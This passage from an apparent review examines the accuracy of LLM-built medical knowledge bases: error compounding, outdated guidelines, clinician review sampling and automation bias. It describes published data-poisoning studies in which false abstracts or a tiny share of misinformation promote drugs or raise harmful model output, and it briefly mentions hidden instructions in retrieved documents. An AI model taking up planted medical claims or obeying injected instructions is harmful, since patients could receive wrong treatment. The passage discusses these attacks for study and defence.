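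Studying how clinicians respond to alerts leaves a similar gap, because they can't dismiss an alert that never appears. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch et al., 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic by looking at the ones users had dismissed. This is a good way to find needless alerts, and 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals.

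Artificial patient records can reveal some silent errors. A tester could create one with a haemorrhage and a warfarin prescription, run the query and check whether the patient appears. This tests the triples, codes and query together, which the veterans' hospitals failed to do. But each test covers only a situation that someone has thought of, and language models make mistakes that people may not expect.

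### How errors combine

Advice often depends on more than one triple. Before it suggests a drug, software might check what the drug treats, whether any of the patient's other diseases rule it out, and whether it interacts with their other medicines. If the advice draws on n triples, each has a probability p of being correct, and errors are independent, then the probability that at least one triple is wrong is:

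1 − pⁿ

With five triples that are each 95% reliable, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23%, the same as for a statement with five added fields. The table shows how quickly this risk grows.

| Reliability of each triple | 5 triples | 10 triples | 20 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 85% | 56% | 80% | 96% |

However, errors are often not independent. If the software gives a disease the wrong code, every triple about that disease is wrong. At one extreme, all five triples are wrong for 5% of the advice, which then has no sound basis, and all five are right for the rest. At the other extreme, no piece of advice has more than one wrong triple, and 25% of the advice rests on a wrong triple. Both cases average 0.25 wrong triples per piece of advice.

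Clustered errors can make the overall figure look better while leaving some patients much worse off. If the errors cluster in rare diseases, most clinicians will find the system reliable, and people with those diseases will get most of the bad advice.

Mistakes that several models share may also be harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues found an imprecise relation in 27% of the 82 wrong guideline triples that all three of their models produced, compared with 11% of all wrong triples. A smaller share of these 82 contradicted the source or lacked support in it. Imprecise triples are close to the truth, so a clinician may accept advice based on them.

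A wrong triple also does not always change the outcome. Suppose a query looks for untreated patients among 1,000 people with a disease, 900 of whom take a real treatment. The knowledge base wrongly lists another drug as a treatment. This does not affect the results for the 900, but if 10 of the other 100 take that drug, the query wrongly counts them as treated. The error affects only 1% of all the patients, but the query misses 10% of the untreated patients it was meant to find.

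The type of error also matters. *GraphMed-LT* (2025) describes a system that stores facts from a medical conversation in a graph with background knowledge. The researchers altered 20% of the triples in different ways. Wrong relations reduced the accuracy of the system's answers most. Irrelevant background triples reduced it least, partly because the system kept background knowledge separate from facts about the patient. The untreated-patient query has no such protection, since one extra "treats" triple is enough to remove a patient from the list.

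For these reasons, a builder cannot convert precision directly into a rate of wrong advice. The 23% figure is the share of advice that relies on at least one wrong triple. To find out how much of the advice is itself wrong, the builder has to test the finished advice.

### Stored graphs and live models

Instead of storing triples, software could ask a language model about each patient as needed. Handler argues that a stored graph may be cheaper, faster, "safer" and "surer".

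The first two are plausible for a hospital that runs many queries. Handler expects database queries to be orders of magnitude faster in many cases but gives no measurements. A fair cost comparison would also have to include the experts who check and update the graph.

Handler uses "safer" mainly to mean that the hospital does not have to send sensitive data to an outside company. The hospital is also less exposed if the company raises its prices, changes the model or withdraws it. These are real benefits, but they do not make the medical advice more accurate. A hospital could also get most of them by running a model on its own servers, although Handler warns that the equipment may be too expensive for many hospitals.

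"Surer" means more consistent and easier to check. A live model's answers vary, whereas a stored triple stays the same until someone changes it. An expert can inspect the triple and correct it once, which fixes the advice for every later patient. People can also trace a recommendation back to the triples that produced it.

The same stability means that a stored error is repeated for every patient. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time. If software asks it separately for each of 1,000 patients, about 100 will get the wrong answer. If the builder asks once and stores the result, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of wrong answers is 100 either way. Storing the answer is better if someone checks it before use, but without that check, a single wrong answer can reach every patient.

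A stored triple also loses the model's hedging. A live model might write that a drug "may help some patients" or that a doctor should first check kidney function, but the triple records only "treats". A live model that received the patient's whole record could also flag the danger if a bleeding patient was taking warfarin, whereas the query only checks whether a drug is on a list. But a model can sound confident when it is wrong, so its hedging is not a reliable safeguard.

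Being able to trace advice to its source helps little when an error suppresses an alert, because nobody asks why an alert did not appear. Software could log every patient it counts as treated, along with the triple that led it to do so. A reviewer who saw "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" in that log would recognise the mistake at once.

### Limiting the use

Handler proposes limiting the knowledge base to low-risk uses, such as quality reviews that involve an expert, and allowing only people who can tell correct from incorrect output to use the system. Handler presents the search for untreated patients as part of a research project, not as a bedside alert.

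A quality review is a sensible place to start because no patient's immediate treatment depends on it, but both false and missing triples tend to go unnoticed there. An expert who reads only the flagged records will catch needless flags but miss the patients whom the query left out. The expert also needs to read a random sample of unflagged records to find those patients.

An alert for haemorrhage would be a poor choice because a mistake could be fatal and the clinician has little time to check. The US Food and Drug Administration treats software for time-critical decisions more strictly for the same reasons.

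The risk also depends on whether the software replaces existing checks. If a hospital adds the untreated-patient query to the checks it already does, a patient the query misses is no worse off than before. But if staff stop doing their own checks because they expect the software to flag every untreated patient, the same unnoticed error can leave the patient without treatment.

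## Outdated, false and planted information in the sources

A model can copy a statement correctly and still add a wrong triple to the knowledge base, because the source may be outdated, mistaken or deliberately false. Comparing the triple with its source will not reveal the error, since the two agree.

### A recommendation that disappeared

The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline told doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2025 edition dropped the drug after it lost its US approval for that cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of outdated advice that a model can keep repeating.

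Suppose a builder extracted the triple "sacituzumab govitecan, treats, urothelial cancer" from the 2024 edition, then ran the same software on the new edition a year later. The new edition omits the recommendation, so the model extracts nothing about it. Because nothing conflicts with the old triple, the knowledge base still lists the drug.

Deleting every triple whose only source is the old edition could remove correct ones, since a new edition may omit a recommendation just because it covers a narrower topic. Deleting the drug altogether would also be a mistake, because doctors still use it for some breast cancers.

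Recalling facts from a model's training has a similar problem. When medical knowledge has changed recently, most of the articles in the training text predate the change, and a prompt such as "What are the medications that treat ...?" does not specify a date.

### How often models repeat old advice

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested eight models on questions from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512. The models, none released after January 2025, were asked whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

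However, a model that guessed among the three answers would also give the outdated verdict about a third of the time. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones, and the other six matched the old ones better by less than five points. The test shows that the models knew little about these questions, but it is weak evidence that they preferred old answers.

In one answer, Mistral 24B wrote that probiotics can prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies, and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. That review had strongly supported a change in practice, but the 2023 update called for more large trials. Older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, and Vladika and colleagues found that OLMo 2's public training text mentioned them more often than newer ones.

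Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. The options were the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and the two wrong answers combined 2.9%, so most of its mistakes were outdated advice. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated advice 25.3% of the time.

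Accuracy also fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date when each model's training data ended. A builder therefore can't assume that a model knows every change made before that date. These questions named the guideline's year, a hint that most prompts for building a knowledge base would lack.

Letting the model search for guidelines did not reliably improve its score. In this part of the study, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with one set of search tools and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents that may have conflicted with it.

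### Giving the model the new guideline

A builder could update a knowledge base by showing a model the old recommendation and the new text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this on 1,709 guideline changes. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, included all of it, and was clinically correct.

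| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, left out or distorted part of the change in about one answer in five. Common faults included missing conditions, the wrong group of patients and the wrong strength of recommendation. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

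Zeng and colleagues also instructed Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new guideline. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole change stayed almost the same.

Of the 1,709 changes, 541 were additions, the largest group, and only 75 were removals. A builder who only adds triples from each new edition will capture the additions but miss removals such as that of sacituzumab govitecan.

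### False abstracts in a knowledge graph

Someone who wants to promote a drug could publish a false paper for builders of a medical knowledge base to collect. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, simulated this with a graph built from 3,818,528 papers and containing 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Software used the pattern of links in the graph to rank the drugs by their relevance to a disease.

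The researchers chose drug-disease pairs, added one false abstract per pair to the real abstracts, and rebuilt the graph. This moved 71.3% of the pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. In a simpler test, they added one false link directly to the graph, and the share of promoted drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%.

The effect was this large because most possible pairs have no direct link, and one new link can outweigh a lot of indirect evidence. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote. A graph built from preprints (papers posted before peer review) was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Larger graphs with more types of information were more resistant.

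This graph was a tool for finding research candidates, and a high rank is different from a stored "treats" triple. A knowledge base that lists treatments may be easier to corrupt, because a drug appears on the list once the false triple is stored, without any ranking. MedKGent's confidence score would not necessarily prevent this, because a false abstract can be clear.

Yang and colleagues also tested a strict filter on suspicious links, which weakened the attack but removed many genuine links too. When they used GPT-4 to screen the abstracts, 78.2% of the false ones passed. Human evaluators also had difficulty telling the false abstracts from real ones.

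### False text in training data

A model that answers from recall has no document collection for an attacker to target, but its training text can contain planted falsehoods. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained models on The Pile, a public collection of text, after replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in every 100,000, made harmful output more likely. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports the increase as 4.8%.

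The altered models scored as well as the unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are mostly exam questions on many subjects, so false statements about a few topics may hardly affect the total score. A builder who picks a model by its benchmark score could therefore unknowingly choose an altered one.

The models had only 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how much false text it would take to attack a much larger model, or whether anyone has tried it on a commercial model.

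Alber and colleagues also built a screen for harmful output. GPT-4 turned the model's text into triples, and software looked for each one in a biomedical knowledge graph. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five alarms was false.

The screen's reliability depends on the graph it uses. According to the supplement to Alber and colleagues' article, software compiled this graph from PubMed abstracts and full papers, so false claims from a paper could in principle enter it too. The researchers also tried UMLS, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested, so a screen based on it would have rejected most correct statements.

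### A made-up disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes the clues they left. The lead author's name meant "the lying loser", one paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

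By April 2024, chatbots were repeating the claims about bixonimania, an invented disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which summarises Nature's report, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, which makes them weaker evidence, but others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids.

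Osmanovic Thunström presents the result as a lesson about training data, but the timing suggests that at least some of the answers came from web search. Models are usually trained on text collected months before their release, whereas a chatbot with web search can find a new page almost immediately. The experiment is therefore better evidence about systems that search while they answer than about models that rely on training alone.

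Drawing terms from a terminology gives a knowledge base some protection against invented diseases. Darth Vecdor queries the language model only about terms in a terminology, so it would not query bixonimania unless SNOMED CT included it. A system that extracts the name from a preprint and matches it to the term with the nearest vector is more exposed, because it could attach the preprint's false statements to a real condition, such as darkening of the skin around the eyes. A terminology does not protect against false claims about real diseases.

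### Generated text that becomes a source

Researchers fear a loop in which models write false statements, the statements enter papers or databases, and later models learn them. There is good evidence for parts of this loop.

Generated text is entering the literature. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing assistance from language models. Much of this could be harmless editing, but an audit by the same team flagged thousands of references in PubMed Central papers as suspected fabrications. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

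False statements can also move from a weak source to a stronger one. A peer-reviewed paper cited a bixonimania preprint and described the condition as emerging. Osmanovic Thunström says the paper made the chatbots treat the condition as more credible. People wrote the original hoax, so this is not an example of a model reusing its own earlier error.

Experiments show what could happen if language models were trained only on other models' output. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 216,307 radiology reports. They then trained each new copy on the previous copy's output. After four such rounds, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports.

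Rare findings disappear partly by chance. If a finding occurs in one report in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of containing none:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on that sample has no example of the finding, so its reports will probably lack it too. This process, called model collapse, would be especially harmful for knowledge bases about rare diseases. But real training data still contains human writing, and He and colleagues found that mixing in real reports and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety.

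The scale of the problem outside the laboratory is uncertain. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study of how generated text might spread between models, mentions that up to 74% of new web pages may contain such text, but calls this a projection. No published study appears to have traced a false medical statement from one model into a paper or database and then into a later model's triples.

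Knowledge bases could add to the loop themselves. If one builder publishes a million triples recalled from a model, another may download them and treat them as independent confirmation of a similar model's output.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to extract only from selected sources, such as current guidelines and official drug labels. This excludes blog posts and most planted papers. It also leaves gaps, especially for rare diseases that have no guideline, and a reputable source can still be out of date. Builders who rely on what the model recalls from training can't choose the sources, because the company that trained the model selected the text.

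Sources can also be used to attack the extraction process. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that a retrieved document may contain hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour. It recommends checking where retrieved content comes from and running the software in an isolated environment.

Checking for retractions catches some false papers, but language models are poor at it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles from various fields. Without web access, the models recognised only 12% to 18% as retracted. The builder should instead compare each paper's identifier with a list of retractions, and repeat this regularly because a retraction may come years after publication.

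When a paper is retracted, its influence on the graph has to go too. In MedKGent, the score of a triple that rests on several papers would become:

Score without the paper = 1 − (1 − current score) / (1 − the paper's own score)

For example, if a triple scores 0.97 and a journal retracts a paper that scored 0.9, the triple's score falls to 1 − 0.03/0.1, or 0.7. This calculation requires a record of each paper's score. If the retracted paper scored 1, the formula divides by zero, and the builder has to recalculate the triple's score from the remaining papers. These corrections don't remove false papers that nobody has retracted.

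Giving each triple an expiry date helps catch outdated information. Miller's estimate that preferred treatments have a half-life of a few years gives a rough idea of how long a triple should last. If the half-life is four years, about 16% of treatment triples will be out of date after one year and 29% after two. A shorter expiry period catches more of them but creates more work. With 10,000 triples and a two-year limit, reviewers must check 5,000 a year.

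Builders should review expired triples rather than have the software delete them automatically. If the software stops using an expired contraindication, the warning disappears and nothing alerts anyone to the error. A fixed expiry date also misses urgent changes, such as the withdrawal of a drug a month after the last review, so builders need to watch for new labels and guideline editions. They can do this only if they have recorded which edition each triple came from.

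Correcting the model is less dependable than correcting the triples. Huang and colleagues tried two methods that edit facts inside Qwen3-4B. One raised the model's score on cancer staging from 57.6% to 63.8% but lowered its score on a broader test of clinical conversations from 0.247 to 0.099. Further training on questions that required matching related cases to current advice worked better. It raised the two scores to 64.8% and 0.263, though more than a third of the staging answers were still wrong.

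Requiring several independent sources makes a single planted paper less dangerous, but it is hard to decide which sources are independent. Ten papers may all repeat one trial, one old guideline or one model's output, and MedKGent's formula would count each paper as new evidence.

Requiring more than one source also delays correct information. A new drug may have only one reliable source, its label, and a rare disease may have only one good study. Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote falsely, so the rule is hardest to apply where it is most needed. A builder could accept a single source if it is an official label, and send other single-source triples to a clinician.

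## Review by clinicians and how much of a knowledge base it can cover

A knowledge base of 100,000 triples with 95% precision contains 5,000 wrong triples. Few builders can pay clinicians to check all 100,000, so they usually have them review a sample. A small sample supports only limited conclusions, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

### What an error-free sample shows

Suppose clinicians check 50 randomly chosen triples and find them all correct. If a proportion p of the whole knowledge base is wrong, the chance that n random triples are all correct is:

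(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 3%, a clean sample of 50 would occur about 22% of the time, so the result does not rule out that rate. With an error rate of 6%, it would occur only 4.5% of the time. By convention, a 95% confidence limit rules out the error rates that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

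Dividing 3 by the number of triples gives almost the same answer.

| Triples checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong triples this allows in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, reviewers therefore need to check about 3,000 triples and find no errors. A knowledge base with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would still fail this test 78% of the time because the sample would contain at least one error. A sample with one error has to contain about 4,700 triples to support the same limit.

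The number of facts that must be checked to estimate a knowledge base's accuracy hardly depends on its size, unless the sample is a large part of it. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, compared three knowledge graphs that were about 90% accurate and ranged from 1,860 facts to more than 100 million. Estimating accuracy to within five percentage points meant checking 116 to 132 facts on average for each graph.

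A margin of five points is too wide for medicine, however. If a knowledge base has a precision of 95%, give or take five points, it could contain anything from no wrong triples to 10,000 in 100,000. The sample size for a margin e around a precision q is roughly:

n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / e²

At 95% precision, a margin of five points takes 73 triples and a margin of one point takes about 1,825.

The formula behind this calculation is unreliable when nearly every triple is correct. If all 30 triples in a sample are correct, it gives a precision of 100% with no margin of error. Marchesin and Silvello show that this can happen even with a graph that is only 90% accurate. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 89% to 100% for the same sample. In 1,000 repeated trials on a graph with 99% accuracy, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 20% of the time, while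 the Wilson interval did so more than 95% of the time.

The 95% in these limits describes how often the method works over many samples, but people tend to misread it as the probability that this particular knowledge base has an error rate below 5.8%. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) proposes Bayesian intervals, which do give such a probability. These require a prior, an assumption about which error rates were likely before the review. If the prior treats every error rate as equally likely, a sample of 50 triples with no errors gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.7%. This is close to the original 5.8%, but a more optimistic prior would lower it without any new evidence.

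### The cost in reviewer hours

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, divide review time into two parts. The reviewer first works out who or what a triple is about, then checks the fact. In a test on a graph about films, one reviewer took much longer over 50 facts about 50 subjects than over 50 facts about 11 subjects. With the average times that Gao and colleagues estimated, the cost is:

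Time = 45 seconds × number of subjects + 25 seconds × number of triples

At this rate, 3,000 triples about different subjects take 58 hours. Checking all 100,000 triples, with five for each subject, takes about 940 hours.

Medical triples probably take longer to check than facts about films, especially if the model recalled them and there is no source passage to read. If a clinician needs five minutes to find and read the evidence for each one, a sample of 3,000 would take 250 hours. The whole knowledge base would take more than 8,300 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A second reviewer would double these figures. Marchesin and Silvello's 2024 study used DisGeNET, which has nearly three million facts about genes and diseases, as one of its test graphs, but with artificial labels because they could not afford an expert review.

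Reviewing several triples about each subject saves time. In groups of five, 3,000 triples take 28 hours instead of 58. But errors about the same subject often occur together, so five triples about one disease provide less information than five about different diseases. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of triples per subject, and ρ is the correlation in correctness between triples about the same subject. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of separately chosen triples that would provide the same information. If ρ is 0.2, groups of five have a design effect of 1.8, so it takes 5,400 grouped triples to match 3,000 separate ones. Checking them takes 51 hours, which removes most of the time saved by grouping. If the only errors are wrong disease codes, each of which makes every triple about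 that disease wrong, ρ is 1 and five triples about a disease provide no more information than one.

### Sampling by relation type and by possible harm

A random sample contains few triples of any rare type. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 triples are treatments and 1,000 are contraindications. If 96% of the treatments and 70% of the contraindications are correct, the overall precision is 95.7%, even though 300 contraindications are wrong. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 contraindications. Even if all 30 were correct, the error rate for contraindications could be as high as 9.5%.

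A builder can avoid this by sampling each relation separately (stratified sampling). Showing that a relation's error rate is below 1% takes a sample of 299 triples with no errors. For 28 relations, that is 8,372 triples, which would take about 163 hours to review at 70 seconds each. If a relation has only a few hundred triples, reviewers may as well check them all.

Builders can also group triples by how doubtful they look. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, used the votes of four language models to form the groups, then had people judge a sample from each. This reduced the work of human review by 11% to 54% on graphs of general facts. When the researchers estimated accuracy from the models' votes alone, the estimates were off by up to 45%.

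Another option is to choose which triples to check based on what depends on them. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024), in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, gave priority to facts that were useful for later tasks. For medical advice, a builder could instead give priority to triples where an error could cause more harm, and check a larger share of those about anticoagulants or insulin than of those about skin creams.

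If reviewers check a larger share of high-risk triples than of the rest, the builder has to correct for this when estimating overall precision. Suppose reviewers check half of 2,000 high-risk triples and find 10 errors, then check 1% of the other 98,000 and find 49. The estimated number of errors is 10 × 2 + 49 × 100, or 4,920, which is 4.9% of all 100,000 triples. Dividing the 59 errors found by the 1,980 triples checked would give 3%.

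The query determines which triples are high-risk. For a contraindication alert, missing triples are the greater danger, so reviewers also need to check a sample of drug labels for warnings that the knowledge base lacks.

### An audit of 50 triples

*Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* describes a graph in which a language model chose the relations between medical codes that often appeared together in hospital records. In an audit from April 2026, two clinicians from the University of Kansas Health System each rated 50 triples on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct), and the mean was 4.84. The small sample limits what this result shows about the rest of the graph.

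The published spread of the ratings implies that no triple averaged below 4, or "somewhat correct". The mean of 4.84 alone could not show this, because 48 triples scoring 5 and two scoring 1 would have the same mean. The result amounts to 50 triples without a clear error, which in a random sample would still allow an error rate of nearly 6%.

But the researchers took five triples from each of the ten most common relation types rather than a random sample. All five "treats" triples received perfect scores, which only shows that the error rate for "treats" is below 45%. The ten types also included "co-occurs with", which is easy to get right when the researchers had already selected pairs that appeared together, and "no significant relation", which had the lowest mean score, 4.40.

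The audit provides no evidence about 18 of the graph's 28 relation types. These include all three types of contraindication: between a drug and a disease, between two drugs, and between a procedure and a disease or drug. The model may be less reliable on these, and a mistake could do more harm than a wrong "co-occurs with" triple.

The paper describes the audit as a small initial check. The graph was meant to help predict patients' next diagnoses, and a few wrong triples may matter little for that purpose. Decision support would need a much larger review. For example, MedKGent's two experts judged 2,767 triples, which reduced the sampling error to roughly one percentage point, although they accepted imprecise relations.

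### A fuller review of a heart failure graph

In *Knowledge graph construction for heart failure using large language models*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2024) describe a review of the whole graph instead of a sample. They divided guidelines, papers and medical websites into 287 passages of 500 to 700 words and used GPT-3.5 to extract triples from them.

Seven junior doctors and graduate students with backgrounds in cardiovascular medicine extracted triples by hand so that the researchers could compare them with the model's. Three senior heart specialists then reviewed both sets of triples, correcting wrong ones, adding missing ones and revising the list of allowed relations. When the specialists disagreed, they accepted the answer that two of them shared.

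Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most triples are correct. Two reviewers who each approved 95% of triples at random would agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would be 0. A high kappa shows that reviewers apply similar standards, though they can still agree on a wrong answer.

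The junior group's results show how hard the task is for people. Judged against the specialists' answers, 81.2% of the relations the junior group extracted were correct, and the group found 80.7% of the relations in the text. For GPT-3.5, given ten examples, the corresponding figures were 80.7% and 84.3%. Neither set of relations was good enough to use without the specialists' review.

The language model saved time on drafting but not on review. Extracting the triples from one passage by hand took an average of 63.3 minutes, compared with about one minute for GPT-3.5. The specialists spent 30.7 minutes per passage reviewing the hand-made triples and 32.1 minutes reviewing the model's. A better model would make fewer errors for them to correct, but they would still have to read every triple.

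Reviewing the 287 passages took about 154 hours, at 32.1 minutes each. The finished graph has 10,734 triples, so the review took roughly 52 seconds per triple. At that rate, 100,000 triples would take about 1,430 hours. The paper does not specify whether 32.1 minutes is one specialist's time or the total for all three. If each specialist spent that long, the total review time would be three times as long.

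Even this review left faults in the graph. In a published example, the graph lists both "coronary artery bypass grafting" and "coronary artery bypass surgery" as surgical treatments for heart failure, although they are the same operation. The duplicate is harmless, but three specialists and an automatic merging step failed to remove it. Xu and colleagues do not report an independent estimate of how many wrong triples remained.

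The two-out-of-three rule also affects how many errors remain. Suppose each specialist misses a wrong triple 30% of the time, independently of the others. The triple will then stay 22% of the time, because at least two specialists will miss it. If one objection were enough to remove a triple, only 2.7% of the wrong ones would stay. But if each specialist also wrongly objected to 5% of the correct triples, this stricter rule would remove 14% of them, compared with less than 1% under the majority rule. A builder could check a triple further after one objection rather than delete it.

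### How often reviewers miss errors

The calculations for error-free samples assume that reviewers catch every error. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, show why this assumption is unsafe.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

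*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored an average of 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

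Experience reduces clinicians' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

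None of these experiments involved triples, so their error rates may not apply directly. In some ways, triples should be easier to review, because the reviewer only has to find errors, whereas a doctor answering messages also has to deal with the patient's request. A triple also lacks the polished prose that can make a bad answer convincing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Kaur and colleagues in which healthcare professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies above doctors' replies for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy.

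Triples are also harder to review because one such as "drug X, treats, disease Y" offers little context that might expose a mistake, whereas a doctor can compare a draft with the patient's record. The work is repetitive, and Xu and colleagues note that annotators tire easily. Errors may also be rarer than in Qazi and colleagues' trial, where half the cases in the altered group came with wrong advice. At 95% precision, only one triple in 20 is wrong, and a reviewer who has just approved 40 correct triples may read the next one less carefully.

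Missed errors weaken the conclusions from a sample. If reviewers detect a proportion d of the wrong triples, the limit on the error rate is approximately:

3 / (n × d)

If reviewers detect 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 50 triples shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to review 5,000 triples without finding an error, compared with 3,000 if they caught every error. If they catch one error in three, they would need to review 9,000.

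A full review is also limited by the errors clinicians miss. If clinicians check all 100,000 triples and catch 60% of the 5,000 errors, 2,000 wrong triples remain. Precision rises from 95% to only about 98%, even if they never delete a correct triple.

How the task is presented may affect how many errors reviewers catch. A screen that displays "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" with an "approve" button makes it easy to agree. A reviewer who sees only the two terms and has to choose the relation must think about the answer before comparing it with the model's. This takes longer, so a builder might reserve it for high-risk triples. Hiding the model's confidence score and explanation until the reviewer has answered could also reduce their influence.

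### Estimating the missed errors

Two reviewers who check the same triples separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 errors.

The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the 15 errors that the second reviewer found are half of the total, there are about 30:

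Estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both

= 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two reviewers therefore missed about five. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

With so few errors, the estimate is uncertain. If the reviewers had both found eight of the same errors instead of ten, the estimated total would have been 37 or 38, and with 12 in common it would have been 25.

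The method also assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose the sample contains another 20 wrong triples that match an outdated guideline both reviewers learned from. Neither notices them, so the counts stay at 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate stays at 30. The true total is 50, and the reviewers have missed 25 errors instead of the estimated five.

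The estimate is also too low if one reviewer can see the other's marks, because copying increases the overlap. Reviewers with different specialities may share fewer blind spots. But if a pharmacist mostly finds dosing errors and a cardiologist mostly finds wrong diagnoses, their overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high.

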